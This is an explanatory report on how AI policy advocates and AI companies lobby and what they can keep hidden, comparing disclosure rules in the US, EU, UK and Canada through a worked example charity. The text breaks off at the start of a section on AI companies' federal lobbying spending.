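# Disclosure and Secrecy in AI Safety Advocacy and Lobbying

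## How advocates influence AI policy and what can be hidden

Advocates on artificial intelligence (AI) policy try to influence which AI laws governments pass, how strictly they enforce them, and whom they ask for advice. Some advocates think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future. They push for measures such as mandatory testing of powerful models, and a few want development stopped. AI companies and their investors also lobby, on a larger scale and often for lighter rules.

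Much AI policy advocacy happens out of public view. Low-visibility advocacy is any attempt to influence policy in which the activity, the funder, the advocate's real position or the advocate's affiliations are not readily visible to the public. The term covers both routine policy work and practices that most people would call deceitful, so the label alone does little to show whether a practice is deceitful.

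### Who is trying to influence AI policy

Technology companies spend the most to influence AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms spending millions on federal lobbying. Koltai reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the main donors to Leading the Future, an election-spending group that opposes rules it believes would slow innovation.

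Many of the organisations worried about an AI catastrophe grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by reasoning from evidence. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of their leading funders. Anthropic blurs the line between companies and safety advocates because it sells some of the most capable models and has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for tighter AI safety rules.

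Other groups focus mainly on present harms, such as those to children or privacy, and their alliances shift. In January 2026, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they would support a California measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. By March, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) had joined child-safety groups in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure because, they argued, it protected the company and limited families' ability to sue.

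### The channels

Direct lobbying is communicating with officials or their staff to influence a law, rule or other government decision, though much of it looks more like unpaid help. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) describes how this works, drawing on experience as co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. Newcomers tend to deliver an urgent message regardless of what the official needs that day. A more patient advocate finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it, perhaps makes an introduction, and waits. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the advocate's own concern.

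Advocates can get their own text into official documents. When a UNESCO working group drafted a report on red lines for AI, the draft covered how people use AI but included almost nothing on how AI systems themselves might behave. CeSIA objected, wrote a section on behaviour, and got it included. Charbel-Raphael estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible in this way, consisting of private memos and letters each meant for a single policymaker. This is one advocate's figure for one organisation, in a country where a handful of people in the executive make most decisions about AI, so it would be rash to apply it to the whole field.

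Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press officials on a law or decision, and industry can fund it. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign by Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, in favour of federal rather than state regulation. Other public campaigns need very little money. One activist spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. People in the field call relationships within institutions the inside game, and public argument and pressure the outside game. AI safety advocates have historically preferred the inside game, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and some still fear that a mass movement would polarise the issue or leave them with bad proposals.

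Advocates and companies also pay for research, which legislators and their staff then cite. The industry has an advantage here that doesn't depend on lobbying budgets because, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out, the companies that regulation would affect do much of the AI research a regulator would want to rely on. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that groups worried about AI also fund Tarbell, an organisation that supports journalists covering AI.

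A quieter method is to place experts in government. Fellowship programmes recruit specialists to work in legislators' offices or agencies, sometimes with an outside funder paying their salaries, as with the Horizon fellowship in the United States. These fellows can influence policy without lobbying the office, because drafting its memos is part of their job.

The last method is election spending. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that two rival networks, Leading the Future and the one around Public First Action, put $50.7 million into the 2026 US congressional primaries. Such spending does not guarantee results, and most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

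### Charities, social welfare groups and super PACs

In the United States, an organisation's legal form largely determines which of these channels it may use and whether it must name its donors. A 501(c)(3) organisation, or charity, may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare group, may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. Neither generally has to name its donors publicly, as Chung explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

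The tax definition of lobbying is also narrower than the everyday one. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, as well as contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. An American charity could therefore do much of what CeSIA does in Paris without using up its lobbying allowance.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It must name its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Dark money, which is political spending whose original source is not publicly disclosed, can still flow through a super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is Dark Money?* explains that when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors.

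Both AI networks include a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future is a super PAC and names its donors, but Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) notes that its linked nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to. In the other network, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), has passed about $24 million to three super PACs, according to filings collected by Koltai, which list Public First Action as the source. Anthropic announced its own gifts to the group, but Sledge reports that it barred their use on elections. If that condition covers everything Anthropic gave, the $24 million came from other donors, and in February 2026 Axios knew of no other disclosed donor. The side asking AI companies for more transparency has therefore been less transparent about its election funding than Leading the Future's super PAC.

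### Four things that can be hidden

An advocate can hide the activity itself. For example, the director of a think tank might meet a minister's adviser every month without any diary, register or website recording the meetings.

An advocacy campaign can be highly public while its funder stays hidden. For example, a chip manufacturer could pay the full cost of a parents' association's full-page newspaper advertisements against an AI bill without being named in them.

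An advocate can also hide a position. For example, a campaigner who wants a ban on training any larger AI models might tell a legislative committee that a modest reporting rule would satisfy her, while privately regarding it as the first step towards the ban.

Finally, advocates can hide their affiliations. For example, a professor might testify in favour of compulsory audits of AI systems and sign with his university title, but leave out his seat on the board of a company that sells audits.

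In practice, advocates can disclose some of these while hiding others, and a remedy for secrecy about one may do nothing to reveal another. A lobbying register, an official public list of who lobbies, for whom and on what, can expose meetings and sometimes payers, but no register records what a lobbyist privately hopes for. CeSIA keeps its memos private, but its co-founder has said publicly that they exist and what they are for.

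Koltai found that money from Leading the Future paid for two 2026 election advertisements, one praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and one calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs funded by Public First Action also tailored their praise or criticism of President Trump to the audience. None of these advertisements mentioned AI. The sponsors' views on AI are public, but a voter who saw only the advertisement would not have known that AI was the reason for it.

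An author's affiliations can be public knowledge but missing from the article a policymaker reads. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes an earlier article on evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. It cannot have been hard to find out who held that job, but the paper objects that a policymaker reading the article had no prompt to look, and might have weighed it differently after learning of the ties.

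### From lying to not seeking publicity

How an advocate hides something matters as much as what they hide. On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person intending them to believe it. A lobbyist who knows that an AI company funds their group and tells a senator "no company funds us" has lied.

The same lobbyist might mislead by omission, without saying anything false, by truthfully telling the senator "we are a coalition of parents and teachers" and counting on the senator to conclude that parents and teachers are paying. Philosophers call a truthful statement made in order to mislead a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats palters as potential deception but not as lies, and allows that a person can deceive by saying nothing. On one refined definition,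 deceiving someone includes intentionally causing them to go on believing something false, which fits the lobbyist who sees the senator's mistake and deliberately leaves it uncorrected.

Declining to volunteer information is a different case, in which the lobbyist does not mention funding, has no reason to think the senator is mistaken about it, and would answer truthfully if she asked. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson likewise distinguishes withholding information from deception, which he defines roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs. Even a flat refusal to answer is closer to withholding than to deception, since the senator at least learns that there is something she has not been told.

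In the mildest case, a group just doesn't seek publicity. It lists its donors on its website and in its annual report but doesn't issue a press release about them.

Misleading by omission is hard to distinguish from declining to volunteer information, because the same silence can be either, depending on what the listener assumes and whether the speaker is relying on that assumption. This was the issue in a dispute over the California measure. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups for their support, but its messages and website didn't mention OpenAI, which funded it entirely, according to San Francisco Standard reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Some groups signed up without realising whom they were joining. One nonprofit leader stopped short of calling it lying but called the emails "pretty misleading". In OpenAI's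 favour, it had publicly announced its support for the measure in January, and anyone following the issue closely might have guessed that it was funding the coalition. But the coalition was asking other organisations to lend their names, and they would obviously have wanted to know who was paying. If the reporting is right, it seems fair to say the coalition misled them by omission.

### Why a private meeting is ordinary and a hidden sponsor is not

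Politicians and civil servants routinely meet people in private. They want candid advice, including what a company or charity would not say in front of its rivals, and they need to discuss half-formed ideas without seeing them reported in the press. The public loses something, since opponents cannot answer an argument they never hear. But the officials know whom they are meeting and can allow for those people's interests.

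A concealed sponsor takes that ability away. The usual example is astroturfing, in which lobbyists sponsor an interest group that pretends to be a grassroots movement, as Lock and Seele define it in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (2017). Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, built a small mathematical model of the damage. An official must choose how strict a rule to make, *p*, and wants it to match the true level of harm, *θ*, which is either low or high. She does not know which it is. An interest group does know, but its ideal rule always differs from hers by a fixed bias, *δ*, and lobbying costs it an amount *l*. The group's payoff is

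−(*p* − *θ* − *δ*)² − *l*.

As an invented example, suppose harm is either 0 or 10, and an industry-leaning group's ideal rule is 8 points laxer than the official's. If lobbying were free, the group would always claim that harm is low, and the official would learn nothing. Now suppose lobbying costs 100, and the official takes lobbying as a sign that harm is low and silence as a sign that it is high. Lobbying then lowers the rule from 10 to 0. When harm is low, this change is worth 18² − 8² = 260 to the group, if its loss is the squared distance between the rule and its ideal. When harm is high, the group wants some regulation (its ideal is 2), so the change is worth only 8² − 2² = 60. The group therefore lobbies only when harm is low, and the official can safely believe it.

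If a company secretly pays 50 of the 100, the group's own cost drops to 50, which is less than 60, so it lobbies whether harm is low or high. An official who suspects nothing will set a rule of 0 when the harm is 10. An official who suspects secret payments has to discount every group of that kind, including those that nobody paid. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that the official would gain from compulsory disclosure of the payments, though less than one might hope, because a company can turn to other tactics, such as openly paying a group to change its lobbying. The arithmetic would be the same if a safety funder secretly paid a citizens' group to demand stricter rules.

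### Secrecy and consent

Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. Because this test applies to the principle, it can still allow secret acts. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date, but that hardly makes the raid unjust. Advocates can likewise disclose that they send officials private memos and keep sending them, as CeSIA has found. But if a group keeps its name off a coalition so that members will not know whom they are joining, disclosing this would defeat its purpose.

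Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view. He thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. An advocate convinced that a catastrophe is close, and that the public will not understand it in time, may well find that reasoning attractive, but the people affected have no way to check whether the advocate is right.

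Kant's test is limited because the powerful can announce almost anything and still do it. Leading the Future said openly that it would oppose candidates who were not aligned with "the pro-AI agenda", and publicity made the threat no harder to carry out. Neither openness nor a private memo is enough to show whether an advocate is acting well. Each case requires judging whether low visibility is prudent or a sign that the advocate is bypassing the consent of people who would have refused had they known, such as an official weighing a group's evidence or a charity lending its name.

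## What lobbying laws make public

Officials can ask a visitor who is paying for their advice, but the public mostly has to rely on lobbying registers. These differ so much that the same charity could be listed with its main funder in the European Union's register and be absent from the United Kingdom's.

The example here is an invented AI safety charity with a budget of $4 million a year, 90% of it from one foundation. In a given quarter, two of its employees meet officials 12 times, and it spends $30,000 on lobbying, including the cost of their preparation time.

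### Who has to register in the United States

The US federal Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires qualifying lobbyists to register and report their income or spending each quarter. According to the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays them, they make more than one "lobbying contact", and "lobbying activities" take up at least 20% of their time working for that client over any three-month period. An organisation that lobbies through its own staff counts as its own client.

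Someone makes a lobbying contact when they talk or write to a "covered official" on a client's behalf about legislation, regulation or other federal policy. In Congress almost everyone is covered, including members, their staff, and anyone functioning as staff, which would seem to include a fellow paid from outside Congress. In the executive branch, the law covers the President, the Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees, and generals and admirals, but not most career civil servants, even senior ones. The charity could therefore brief the career official in charge of a model-testing programme every week without making a lobbying contact. Asking for a meeting or for news of a bill doesn't count either, as long as the person asking isn't trying to influence anyone.

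Besides contacts, lobbying activities include planning, research and other background work, but only if the person doing the work intends at the time to use it in contacts. A week spent on talking points for a meeting with a senator therefore counts towards the 20%, while a week spent on a paper for general publication probably doesn't, even if the author later gives that senator a copy. Policy researchers have a lot of discretion in estimating their own percentage, and the LDA has no special record-keeping rules for it.

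The same person has to pass both the contact test and the time test to count as a lobbyist. In an example from the guidance, one lawyer talks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for a client on lobbying, while her colleague spends 25% but never contacts officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays it for lobbying.

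Registration also depends on a money test. Since 1 January 2025, a lobbying firm has had to register for a client only if it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 from that client's lobbying in a quarter. An organisation with in-house lobbyists has to register if its lobbying expenses exceed, or it expects them to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. The $16,000 covers the whole organisation's spending on lobbying, including fees paid to outside firms and work by research assistants who never meet an official. Once an organisation meets the tests, it has 45 days to register.

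Suppose each of the charity's two employees spends 25% of their time on lobbying and makes several contacts with covered officials. Both are lobbyists, and the charity must register because its $30,000 lobbying cost is above the $16,000 threshold. If each spends 15% instead, neither is a lobbyist and the charity doesn't have to register, although it may hold the same 12 meetings. This is true even though the cost would still be above the threshold if it fell in proportion to the time, to $18,000. But if one employee did all the work, using 30% of her time, the charity would have to register even though the total hours hadn't changed.

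A charity might divide meetings between two specialists because one understands chips and the other understands biosecurity, or it might do so to stay off the lobbying register. The law treats both cases the same way, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

### What the quarterly reports leave out

A registered organisation files a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists codes for the general issue areas, the specific issues with any bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. When a lobbyist first appears, the organisation must also list any covered government posts that person held in the previous 20 years. It reports its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Twice a year, organisations and individual lobbyists also report their political contributions, including any to federal candidates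 that total $200 or more.

If the charity registers, a reader would learn that it spent $30,000, that its two named employees lobbied the Senate and the House, and which bills they discussed. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate want the entry to give more than a bill number. It should make clear which part of a long bill the client cares about, so that readers don't have to consult other sources.

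The report would not show how much of the $30,000 was spent on each issue. This hardly matters for a small charity, but a technology company that lobbies on AI, taxes and immigration reports one sum for all three, which makes its AI spending hard to isolate. The report also omits the number of meetings and the officials' names, so "Senate" could mean an hour with a committee chair or a phone call to a junior aide.

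Lobbying filings don't have to state the lobbyist's position. A group that wants Congress to pass a reporting rule for AI developers and a group that wants to block it could file almost identical entries. Many advocates publish their positions anyway, but if one of them told a senator something different in private, the filing wouldn't show it.

Most donors are not named in the reports either. A registrant must name another organisation as an affiliate only if that organisation contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter *and* actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. The charity's foundation meets the first condition, since 90% of $30,000 is $27,000. If it only gives money and reads progress reports, it does not meet the second, and its name does not appear.

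Whether the foundation must be named depends largely on how involved it is in the charity's lobbying. If it had a seat on the committee that directs the charity's lobbying strategy, it would count as an active participant. A seat on a board whose only role in the lobbying is to approve the overall budget would probably not be enough, judging by the guidance's examples. Even an active participant can often stay off the form if the charity lists it as a contributor on the charity's website and gives the web address in the registration. This exception doesn't apply if the funder plans or controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which generally means 20% or more.

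When a coalition hires lobbyists, the client under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) is the coalition, not its members. A member that pays $50,000 but takes no part in strategy can remain unnamed. The LDA covers only federal lobbying, so these rules did not apply to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition's campaign on a California measure.

Grassroots lobbying is the largest gap in dollar terms. In the guidance's example, a company that wants a bypass built pays for advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives. The company reports the cost of producing its overall lobbying plan, but not the cost of the advertising space. A campaign like the one Build American AI planned could therefore spend millions of dollars on advertising without any of it appearing in an LDA total.

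Charities and some other organisations can instead report the amount they calculate for tax purposes. That figure includes grassroots lobbying and lobbying of state governments, and organisations that choose this method may not subtract them, but it generally leaves out non-legislative contact with agencies. Two charities doing identical work can therefore correctly report different totals. Each filer ticks a box to show which method it used, and anyone comparing the published figures needs to check it.

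Officials can learn somewhat more than the public. If an official asks a lobbyist during a call or meeting whether they are registered and who their client is, the lobbyist must answer. But the client is the charity, and the law doesn't require the lobbyist to name the charity's American donors.

### Foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires much more detail but applies to fewer people. It covers anyone who does political, public relations or certain other work in the United States in the interests of a "foreign principal", at its order or request or under its direction or control. Foreign principals include governments and political parties, but also companies, foundations and individuals abroad. FARA has no 20% test or minimum spending threshold.

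Registered agents must disclose to the Justice Department their agreement with the principal, what they did for it, and the money they received and spent. They must also label the material they distribute to the public. Some commercial, academic and other work is exempt. An agent of a foreign company or foundation can usually register under the LDA instead, unless a foreign government or party is the main beneficiary.

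A foreign grant does not by itself make a charity a foreign agent. If the foundation funding the example charity were in London and gave general support with no instructions, FARA probably wouldn't apply. It might well apply if the foundation asked the charity to press senators for a particular bill. The exemption for LDA registrants would then be useful, but the charity whose staff each lobby for 15% of their time would have to register voluntarily to use it.

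In February 2025, the Attorney General told prosecutors to reserve criminal FARA charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments, which leaves civil enforcement for ordinary advocacy cases. The Act can still be used against political opponents, and a 2026 request for a FARA inquiry made it part of the dispute over AI advocacy.

### How much a charity may lobby

The LDA sets no limit on lobbying, but tax law limits how much a 501(c)(3) charity can do. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, which is a vague standard. Most charities can instead choose a dollar limit under section 501(h) of the tax code, as *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (2012) explains. They make this choice, known as the 501(h) election, by sending the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a one-page form.

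The ceiling depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", meaning roughly what it spends on its mission. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the bands. A charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of anything above $1.5 million, up to a maximum of $1 million. The first three bands add up to $225,000. If the whole $4 million budget counts, the example charity's yearly ceiling is

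$225,000 + 5% × ($4,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $350,000.

The charity may spend at most a quarter of its $350,000 lobbying ceiling, or $87,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators (Political Law Briefing, 2026). The true figures may be slightly lower because some costs, such as managing investments and certain kinds of fundraising, do not count as exempt purpose expenditures (Minnesota Council of Nonprofits, *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*).

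Spending $30,000 every quarter would come to $120,000 a year, about a third of the $350,000 the law allows the charity. If it spent $400,000, it would owe a 25% tax on the $50,000 excess, or $12,500. A charity that repeatedly exceeds its limit over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

The $1 million maximum applies to any charity that spends $17 million or more, so a charity with a $100 million budget may spend no more on lobbying than one with a $17 million budget. This favours many medium-sized charities over one very large one, though a large organisation can avoid the limit by setting up a separate 501(c)(4).

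Charities also have to publish annual tax returns, which include their lobbying spending whether or not they register under the LDA. So even if both employees lobby for only 15% of their time, a reader could eventually find a yearly figure. Donors are harder to identify, because the schedule that names them to the IRS is generally not public (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Grants from a private foundation are easier to find, because the foundation's own return lists them.

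### The EU names nonprofits' main funders

The EU's Transparency Register covers attempts to influence the European Commission, the European Parliament, the Council and other EU bodies. Registration is officially voluntary, but in practice organisations need it for much important lobbying. Commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists, and speakers at parliamentary committees' public hearings must also be registered.

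The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* define lobbying much more broadly than the LDA does. They count meetings, position papers, open letters, research and grassroots campaigns when the aim is to influence EU policy. They set no minimum amount of time or money, so an organisation with one person lobbying for 10% of the working week should still register.

One exception, which matters a great deal for expert groups, is that an expert who answers an official's specific request for facts or advice is not lobbying. Charbel-Raphael's patient advocate would be lobbying when sending notes to an official, but arguably not when answering the official's eventual call.

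The financial information an organisation must disclose depends on whose interests it represents. Companies and trade associations estimate their annual lobbying costs within a range and name the consultancies they hire. Consultancies name every client and give a revenue range for each. An organisation that does not represent commercial interests publishes its total budget and main sources of funding, and names any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget.

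The example charity would therefore have to name its foundation and give the amount, but unlike a company, it would not have to estimate what it spends on lobbying. The rule is less effective when a charity's funding is split among several donors. Eleven donors could each give an equal share of the budget, a little over 9%, without any of them crossing the 10% line. Some of their names might still appear, since registrants must also list members and disclose sponsors with whom they coordinate their lobbying.

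An organisation's entry in the EU Transparency Register links to its published meetings with Commissioners, their private offices and the Commission's most senior civil servants, the directors-general. The relevant office must publish each meeting within two weeks. Changes to the meeting rules took effect in January and September 2025, according to the register's *Actualité*. The January change extended the Commission's duty to publish meetings to managers below director-general. *Actualité* also announced an automatic comparison between the sums that clients and their consultancies declare.

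Researchers can use such records to compare how often different groups meet officials. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) cites an analysis by Table.Media which found that individual companies had 40% of meetings with Commissioners' offices, trade associations 29% and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 16%, down from 22% for NGOs under the previous Commission. Nobody could produce these figures from LDA reports, although counting meetings doesn't measure influence.

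The register's secretariat checks entries and investigates complaints. It doesn't issue fines, but it can remove an organisation, bar it from registering again for up to two years, and publish the decision. The force of these penalties depends on how much the organisation needs access to Commissioners. Losing that access would badly hurt a trade association in Brussels, but probably wouldn't trouble a group that works through newspaper advertisements.

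A separate EU directive would regulate lobbying on behalf of non-EU governments, making it the closest European counterpart to FARA. BILL's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* listed it as under negotiation between Parliament and Council in December 2025.

### The UK covers only consultants

Under a 2014 Act, a person or business in the UK has to register as a lobbyist only if it is registered for value added tax (VAT) and contacts a minister or a permanent secretary, the top civil servant in a department, on behalf of a paying client. The register lists the lobbyist's clients but not spending, the subject discussed, or the official contacted.

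The UK lobbying register leaves out in-house lobbyists completely. Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review* points out that think tanks and NGOs do not have to register, as they would in Scotland or the EU. The register also excludes contacts with members of Parliament, ministers' political advisers and officials below permanent secretary. In a survey by the lobbyists' professional body, cited by Spotlight on Corruption (2026), 80% of respondents thought the register should cover lobbying of MPs.

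In its *Summary of investigation* on BIC, an organisation that runs secretariats for informal groups of MPs and peers, the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists applied this narrow definition. It found nothing to register, because the groups' parliamentary officers made all the contact with ministers. The Office also cleared a body called LIF, which was not registered for VAT.

Ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, and these could reveal an in-house lobbyist whom the register misses. But the descriptions of the meetings are often too vague to be useful. According to Transparency International UK, "to discuss the industrial strategy" was among the most common in 2025, and it could easily describe a meeting about whether to license large AI models.

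The UK is closer to changing this than it has been for years. The Prime Minister commissioned a review in March 2026, and in July the government's ethics adviser, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, called the current system "wholly inadequate" (Morning Star, *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown*, 2026). The Commission wanted to raise the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000. A bill on in-house lobbyists reached its second reading in the House of Lords that month.

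Since 1 July 2025, the UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has required anyone who carries out political influence activities in the UK at the direction of a foreign power to register them. The political rules concern foreign states, so an ordinary grant from a private American foundation would not trigger them.

### Canada counts everyone's hours together

Canada changed its federal test for when organisations must register their lobbying on 19 January 2026. Since 2009, an organisation had been required to register once lobbying took up about 20% of an employee's time, or roughly 32 hours a month, as McCarthy Tétrault's *The new significant* explains. The threshold is now 8 hours in any four consecutive weeks, combined across the organisation's employees. It also applies to charities and foundations, as Krynitzki (2026) warned Canadian philanthropies in *Policy Advisory*.

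The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations* gives an example of how lobbying hours add up. One employee spends three hours drafting a letter to an official, two others spend a combined three hours on an information package, and four employees attend a half-hour meeting, which counts as two hours. The total is eight hours, so the organisation must register within two months. Time spent urging the public to contact officials also counts toward the threshold.

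A registered organisation must also file monthly communication reports. These give the date, subject and official's name for each arranged call or meeting with a senior office holder, such as a minister, a member of Parliament or a deputy minister. A reader can follow one charity's meetings month by month, which isn't possible with LDA filings. The reports omit letters and emails, even though the time spent writing them counts towards the threshold.

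In the Canadian lobbying register, organisations disclose government funding but not their lobbying costs or private donors. Parliament began reviewing the whole lobbying law in 2026.

### The same charity in four places

The table compares the ordinary lobbying rules and leaves out the separate schemes for foreign agents.

| | United States (LDA) | European Union | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
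| **Who must register** | Lobbying firms and organisations with a paid lobbyist who passes the contact and 20% tests, above $3,500 per client (firms) or $16,000 (in-house) a quarter | Anyone seeking to influence EU policy who wants access such as meetings with Commissioners | VAT-registered consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries for a paying client | Consultants, and organisations whose staff together lobby for 8 hours in any 4 weeks |
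| **In-house staff** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Nonprofits** | Yes | Yes | Not for their own lobbying | Yes |
| **Spending shown** | One total each quarter | Yearly range for companies; total budget for nonprofits | No | No |
| **Funders shown** | Mostly only those who help direct the lobbying | For nonprofits, those above both €10,000 and 10% of budget | Consultants' clients only | Government funding only |
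| **Meetings shown** | No | Yes, with Commissioners, their offices and senior officials | Not in the register; ministers publish their own lists | Yes, monthly, for arranged calls and meetings with senior office holders |
| **Enforcement** | Civil penalties up to $200,000 per violation; up to 5 years in prison | Removal and bans of up to 2 years | Fines up to £7,500 | Fines up to C$200,000; up to 2 years in prison |

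Suppose the charity did the same work in each place. If its two employees each spent 25% of their time lobbying, the US register would show their names and $30,000 of spending, but not the foundation or the 12 meetings. If they each spent 15% of their time lobbying, the register would show nothing.

In Brussels, the charity would need to register to meet Commissioners or their staff in either case. Its entry would show the foundation's $3.6 million, converted into euros, and any of the 12 meetings that were with Commissioners or senior officials. Cutting each employee's time from 25% to 15% would slightly reduce the staffing figure on the form.

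In Ottawa, two employees who each spend 15% of a 40-hour week on lobbying work a combined 48 hours on it in four weeks, six times the threshold. At 25%, they work 80. In either case, the charity would have to register and report its arranged meetings with senior office holders, but it would not have to report its foundation or its $30,000. Splitting the work between two employees makes no difference, because the Canadian test adds their hours together.

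In London, the charity itself would never have to register. If some of the 12 meetings were with ministers, it would appear in their published lists of meetings, though the description might be too vague to show that the subject was AI. If it hired a VAT-registered consultancy to write to a minister, the consultancy would have to register and list the charity as a client.

None of these registers would give the public an organisation's spending, funder and meetings together. The US approach works best for tracking what registered organisations spend, and the Canadian one for finding out whom they met. Lyon and Maxwell worried that someone else might be secretly paying, and the EU's approach is clearly the best of the four for finding that out, at least where one funder dominates.

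### Do lobbyists comply?

Every year the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample of LDA filings. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO sampled 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports, interviewed the lobbyists, and asked them for supporting documents.

Lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94% of reports, and could document every individual lobbyist for 80%. Missing paperwork doesn't prove that a report is wrong, since the law doesn't require lobbyists to keep any. Most of the lobbyists interviewed found the reporting rules easy to follow.

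Disclosure of past government jobs was worse. GAO estimated that 22% of reports may have failed to list a lobbyist's earlier covered government job, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. That information would let a reader spot a former Senate aide lobbying old colleagues. GAO also estimated that 7% of the twice-yearly contribution reports left out at least one political donation, which it could easily check against the Federal Election Commission's own records.

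No outside source exists to verify whether lobbyists have disclosed their affiliated organisations, so GAO had to rely on what they told it. Four lobbyists in the sample said that they worked with affiliates, and one of the four had not disclosed this. A safety charity or an industry group could misreport a funder's role in its lobbying strategy, and an audit of this kind would be unlikely to catch it.

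The government enforces lobbying disclosure laws mostly by sending reminders. When lobbyists fail to file a report, congressional officials refer them to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. By December 2025 that office had received 12,391 referrals covering ten filing years, and about 46% had ended with the lobbyist filing the missing report. Many of the rest concern people who no longer lobby for the firm in question, so the number of unresolved referrals overstates how many lobbyists are refusing to comply. Still, the office reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions in 2025. Its main change that year was to start automatically emailing people who missed a deadline. It has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, with lawyers assigned as needed.

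### Shadow lobbying

None of this covers people who never register. GAO doesn't look for them, and the law doesn't require it to. Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) criticized an earlier audit for the same omission.

People in Washington call unregistered influence work "shadow lobbying". The term covers both people who break the law by failing to register and people who stay within it, like the charity's employees at 15%, perhaps without giving the matter much thought.

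Estimates of how many lobbyists are unregistered vary widely. In 2013, the political scientist Timothy LaPira concluded that Washington had roughly one unregistered advocate for every registered one, which would mean that true lobbying spending was about double the reported amount. At about the same time, another political scientist, James Thurber, put the number of working lobbyists at around 100,000, when some 12,000 were registered, which would mean that nearly nine in ten were unregistered. The estimates probably differ in large part because LaPira and Thurber defined lobbyists differently. Neither estimate is recent or specific to AI.

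British experience suggests that registers can miss lobbyists even when the rules are simple. The outgoing UK registrar, Rich (2025), believed that the overwhelming majority of professional lobbying businesses complied fully. But Rich also reported that the number registered had more than doubled in seven years, and credited this to communication and awareness-raising. If that is right, many firms had probably been lobbying without registering until they learned about the rules.

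In the United States, an organisation's absence from the LDA database is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't lobby. It may have no employee who spends a fifth of their time lobbying, talk mainly to career officials, or spend its money on advertisements. It may also be breaking the law, which GAO's annual audit would not detect.

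## What AI companies and safety groups spend

Lobbying reports omit a lot, but they are the best record of what AI companies and safety groups spend in Washington. Meta usually reports the most spending. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, more than any other Big Tech company.

### Federal lobbying by AI companies

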